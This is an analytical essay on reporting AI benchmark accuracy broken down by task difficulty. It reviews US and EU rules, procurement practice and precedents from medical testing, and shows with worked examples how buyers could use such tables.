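Another of the network's recommendations would make a breakdown less precise. Testers often try several prompts and settings to get a model's best results, and the network warns them not to do this on the items they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for that score. With a 500-item benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 items, or 33 to 50 in each of three equal rows. A model that got every item in the easy row right could still have a true error rate of 6% to 9%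 on such items. The specimen clause requires a table only for benchmarks with at least 300 items. If it counted just the items behind the final score, a benchmark would need 1,000 to 1,500 items to reach that threshold. The network notes, though, that large benchmarks can set aside a smaller share for tuning.

NIST's other draft, AI 200-2, is aimed more at organisations that use AI. NIST announced it in August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and invited comments until October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts with its own objectives and designs an assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure. Marks points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) that the framework has no standard list of tests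 that every system must pass. Buyers who cared about errors on easy tasks could therefore include them, but the framework would not require this of buyers who had never thought about difficulty.

Marks, a risk and compliance adviser, thinks this flexibility is valuable. He expects auditors and executives to push for a standard checklist, and he warns that organisations may then forget what they were trying to learn. The same could happen with a mandatory difficulty table if buyers only checked that the vendor had supplied one. But Marks also wants buyers to ask whether a vendor's benchmark results are evidence about their own intended use, and a buyer whose tasks are mostly routine can't answer that from an average score alone.

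NIST names procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports in its calls for comments on both drafts. It also lists procurers among the people who should find AI 800-3 relevant. NIST evidently expects buyers to read such reports, but that doesn't show that they do.

A difficulty requirement may fit most naturally into a less prominent NIST project on documentation. NIST has drafted a standard for public documents about models and datasets, which lists fields that the documents should or could include. It hopes standards organisations will take up the draft, which would probably change in the process. "Accuracy by judged difficulty" would fit such a list, and buyers could then ask for it by citing the standard.

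### Binding rules in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new one, giving details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require benchmark scores or a breakdown of them by difficulty.

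Federal purchasing rules are more relevant, because they already require agencies to test AI and get documents from vendors. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets these rules in memos. M-25-21, from April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies that buy language models to obtain documents from the vendor, including a model, system or data card. None of the memos requires results broken down by difficulty, but OMB could ask for them in the card without creating a new procedure.

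The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has also proposed a clause for AI contracts. Under the draft in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers would insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause covers where the AI comes from, intellectual property, data use, changes to the product, and performance standards. GSA revised the clause in June, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) gives August 3 as the deadline for comments on the revision.

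The revision shows that GSA considers the government's "unbiased AI" principles important enough for a strict requirement. The March draft told contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems met the principles. The law firm Jenner & Block reports that the June version requires contractors to ensure it, and that this is the only area where the revision is stricter. A failure limit for easy tasks would fit under performance standards, but GSA would first have to define "easy".

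### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the proposal than any US rule, at least for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that companies use to screen job applicants and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy.

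Difficulty can be one of those circumstances. Suppose a hiring tool reads simple CVs well but often misreads those with gaps and overlapping jobs. The provider would have to warn its customers, but a single sentence could be enough, such as "Accuracy may be lower for complex career histories." A difficulty table would show how much lower. It could also show that the tool sometimes fails on simple CVs, which the provider might not know if it had only calculated an average.

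Where the Act requires separate figures, they are for groups of people. Article 13 requires performance on specific persons or groups where appropriate, and Annex IV, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep, requires accuracy by group as well as overall. These provisions, like the original model cards, reflect a concern with fairness. A provider could satisfy both with a breakdown by age and sex.

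These duties fall on whoever provides the high-risk system, often a different company from the one that trained the model. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model has to declare the accuracy of its tool. The model's developer has separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. Annex XII lists what the developer must tell firms that build on its model, such as the intended tasks, the input formats and how the model connects to other software. The list doesn't include accuracy. Annex XI does cover evaluation results, but only for the most capable models, and those documents are for the authorities. The firm that builds the hiring tool therefore can't rely on the Act to get the model's error rate on easy tasks.

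Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that the results hold in real-world conditions. A test whose mix of difficulty differs greatly from that of real use has weak external validity, and a breakdown would help to show this. But the chapter deals with severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it wouldn't lead a developer to publish a breakdown of accuracy on office work.

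European standards bodies are writing technical standards to go with the Act. Companies don't have to follow them, but a system that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An accuracy standard that called for a difficulty breakdown could therefore give companies a strong reason to report one, without any change to the Act. The standards bodies may also have more time to write such a standard. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

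| Rule or guide | Who must follow it | What it asks for that comes closest | Decision a breakdown could inform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, and the circumstances that affect it | Which outputs the system's users have a person check |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation results and limitations | Whether officials ask for more testing |
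| OMB memos | US federal agencies | Testing of high-impact AI, and a model, system or data card | Which models an agency tries out |
| GSA clause (proposed) | Government contractors, if GSA adopts it | Performance standards | Whether the agency accepts the product |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Nobody | Item-level results, as an option | Whether researchers can check a developer's claims |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Nobody | An assessment built around the organisation's own goals | What a buyer measures in its own trial |
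| International best practice | Nobody | A check on the benchmark's difficulty range | Which benchmark a tester runs |

### Precedents from other regulated tests

Regulators in other fields require separate results for different kinds of case. US rules for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as mammograms, require the manufacturer to test enough cases from each important subgroup to report the software's performance on that subgroup with a confidence interval. The labelling must also summarise results by factors such as lesion characteristics and disease stage. This is close to a difficulty breakdown, because small, early tumours are generally harder to see, but the groups are medical categories and nobody has to judge how hard each image looks.

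Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, shows that a large buyer can base a decision on one row of a breakdown. In 2021 it agreed to pay for blood tests for colorectal cancer that detect at least 74% of cancers and correctly clear at least 90% of people without cancer. One such test, Shield, detected 54 of 65 cancers (83%) in its main trial, but only 147 of 1,116 advanced precancerous growths (13%). The detection rate for both groups combined was 17%, which would have made the test look useless, but Medicare covers it because the 74% threshold applies only to cancers.

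The row for precancerous growths also matters, because removing them can prevent cancer. Medicare's rule sets no minimum for that row, so a doctor who read only that the test meets the standard wouldn't learn that it is weak at detecting these growths. Similarly, a buyer who sets a limit for easy tasks may stop paying attention to the other rows.

Medicare also had an advantage that AI buyers lack. A pathologist can determine whether a growth is cancer, so the manufacturer can't improve its score by moving cases from one row to another. The boundary between easy and medium tasks is a convention, so an AI buyer's contract would have to specify it.

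The Princeton researchers offer aviation as a model, where the reliability required of a system depends on the consequences of its failure. Regulators require that failures that could destroy the aircraft occur no more than roughly once in a billion flight hours, but they tolerate minor faults much more often. Buyers of AI might want the same kind of split. An assistant that miscopies a patient's name or a drug dose has failed on an easy task in both cases, but the wrong dose could kill someone. When deciding what to check, a hospital would probably sort tasks first by the harm an error could do. It could then use the difficulty breakdown within the dangerous group, where staff may be tempted to skip checks on tasks that look simple.

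Face recognition provides a precedent for breakdowns that buyers can compare across companies. NIST itself tests companies' algorithms on the same photos and publishes separate error rates for different kinds of photo, such as visa portraits and pictures taken at border crossings, where lighting and pose are worse. NIST may be moving in this direction for newer kinds of AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models in select areas. If NIST had people rate the difficulty of those items, it could publish a breakdown that developers could not influence.

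### What a buyer could do with the table

A buyer would most obviously use a difficulty breakdown to decide which answers staff should check. The buyer in the earlier example has 10,000 tasks, of which 90% are easy, 9% medium and 1% hard. The table shows how many errors would remain for this buyer under different checking policies, assuming staff catch every error in the answers they check and sort tasks by difficulty as the benchmark's raters would.

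| Answers that staff check | Number checked | Errors left with model A | Errors left with model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 244 | 832 |
| Hard only | 100 | 180 | 810 |
| Medium and hard | 1,000 | 90 | 720 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the medium and hard tasks takes a tenth of the effort of checking everything. This removes 63% of model A's errors but only 13% of model B's, because most of B's errors are on easy tasks. A buyer who knew only that both models average 90% might adopt this policy for either one, and would then trust B's output too much.

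Real checkers miss errors, and participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers to hard questions. If staff caught only half the errors in the medium and hard answers, 167 of A's errors would remain instead of 90. The buyer would still be better off with A, but might do better to give the hard tasks to a person from the start, since A fails on nearly two-thirds of them.

A contract could also set a maximum failure rate for easy tasks. Suppose the buyer tests a model on 200 easy tasks of its own and accepts the model if it fails at most four. A model with A's true error rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time, while one with B's rate of 8% would pass less than once in 3,000 tries.

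The buyer could get a similar result without difficulty labels by limiting the average failure rate on its own tasks, which is 2.4% for A and 8.3% for B. But that average depends on the mix of tasks. If the hard share rose from 1% to 10% and the easy share fell to 81%, A's overall failure rate would rise from 2.4% to 8.1% with no change in the model. A vendor might then breach a contract even though its model hadn't gotten worse, or blame a real decline on harder tasks. Separate limits for each difficulty level would avoid both problems, but the two sides would have to agree on the labels beforehand, because otherwise the vendor would have an incentive to label every failed task hard.

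A published table could also shorten a buyer's trial. At three minutes an answer, checking 200 answers from each of ten models would take 100 hours. If the table let the buyer rule out eight models, checking the other two would take 20 hours. The buyer would still have to test those two, since the buyer's easy tasks may differ from the benchmark's.

### Why they might ignore it

There is little direct evidence of what buyers read before choosing a model, and none that any organisation has chosen one by its accuracy at different difficulty levels. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because in the bidding experiment, errors on easy tasks didn't lower what people would pay for an AI tool. But a company that pays staff to check thousands of answers has more reason to care about such errors than a study participant does.

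Large buyers may also prefer to try the models themselves. GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can use several models, and describes it as a way for staff to find useful applications before they make procurement decisions. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* calls the platform a "centralized procurement toolbox". Under an agreement with GSA, NIST's AI centre will help with the testing. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests. ExecutiveGov adds that the plans include guidelines for testing before deployment and tools to measure performance afterwards.

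An agency with that kind of help has less need for a developer's table, because it can see how a model handles the agency's own forms and letters. A small business may have nobody to design a trial and no time to check 200 answers, so a published breakdown could be its only evidence on routine errors. But such a business is also the kind of buyer least likely to read a long model report, so it might depend on a reviewer, a consultant or a website that compares models to use the table.

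USAi could still make a breakdown more useful. If NIST's centre interprets benchmarks for the agencies, a few specialists can read the tables for many buyers. They could also rate the difficulty of a sample of the agencies' tasks and share the results, so that each agency wouldn't have to work out its mix of easy and hard tasks from scratch.

A more serious problem is that different developers' results may not be comparable. One developer's easy row might contain school arithmetic and another's might contain short coding tasks, so a buyer would learn very little by comparing them. If many developers use a benchmark, its makers can solve this by publishing one set of difficulty labels, but that doesn't help with tests that a developer runs only on its own models. The international network advises testers to always score outputs by the same criteria, but says that whether every model should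 get the same prompt depends on the test's purpose. A buyer who wants to know how a model will do with ordinary staff should look for results with ordinary prompts, since a developer's best prompt could prevent errors that those staff would run into.

Regulators, for their part, have concentrated on severe risks. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that it tests their ability to hack. A month later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A benchmark that the company Scale AI made with NIST's centre, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), helps agencies to judge the risk of models in chemistry.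 The centre's latest draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

For risks like these, officials mainly want to know whether a model can do the most dangerous things at all. They might learn that from its accuracy on hard tasks, but not from its error rate on easy ones. If a model's accuracy on a chemistry test rose from 60% to 70%, it would matter whether the gain came from textbook questions or from steps that only specialists can carry out. Experts would have to set the difficulty levels for such a test, and the agency might keep the results secret. So a regulator could use a difficulty breakdown and still have no reason to make developers publish one for ordinary work.

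Officials are also becoming interested in everyday reliability. NIST lists an open research question about how to distinguish a model's best or worst performance from its average reliability. It also asks how well tests before release predict how a system works afterwards. A difficulty breakdown could help answer both questions, but NIST is asking researchers for methods there, not requiring developers to use one.

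According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute suggests that evaluators short of time and money first establish which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. By that standard, the case for a breakdown is good for an office that processes thousands of routine documents and can check only some of them, but weak for a laboratory whose staff would check every answer whatever the breakdown showed.

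GSA could test fairly cheaply whether buyers would act on the table. It could give procurement staff the same description of a job made up mostly of routine tasks, along with reports on two models like A and B, and include the difficulty breakdown for a randomly chosen half of the staff. Those who see only the equal averages should split about evenly between the models. An experiment with about 190 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who choose A. GSA could also ask participants which answers they would have someone check, since the breakdown might change how closely a buyer has staff supervise a model without changing which model the buyer chooses.
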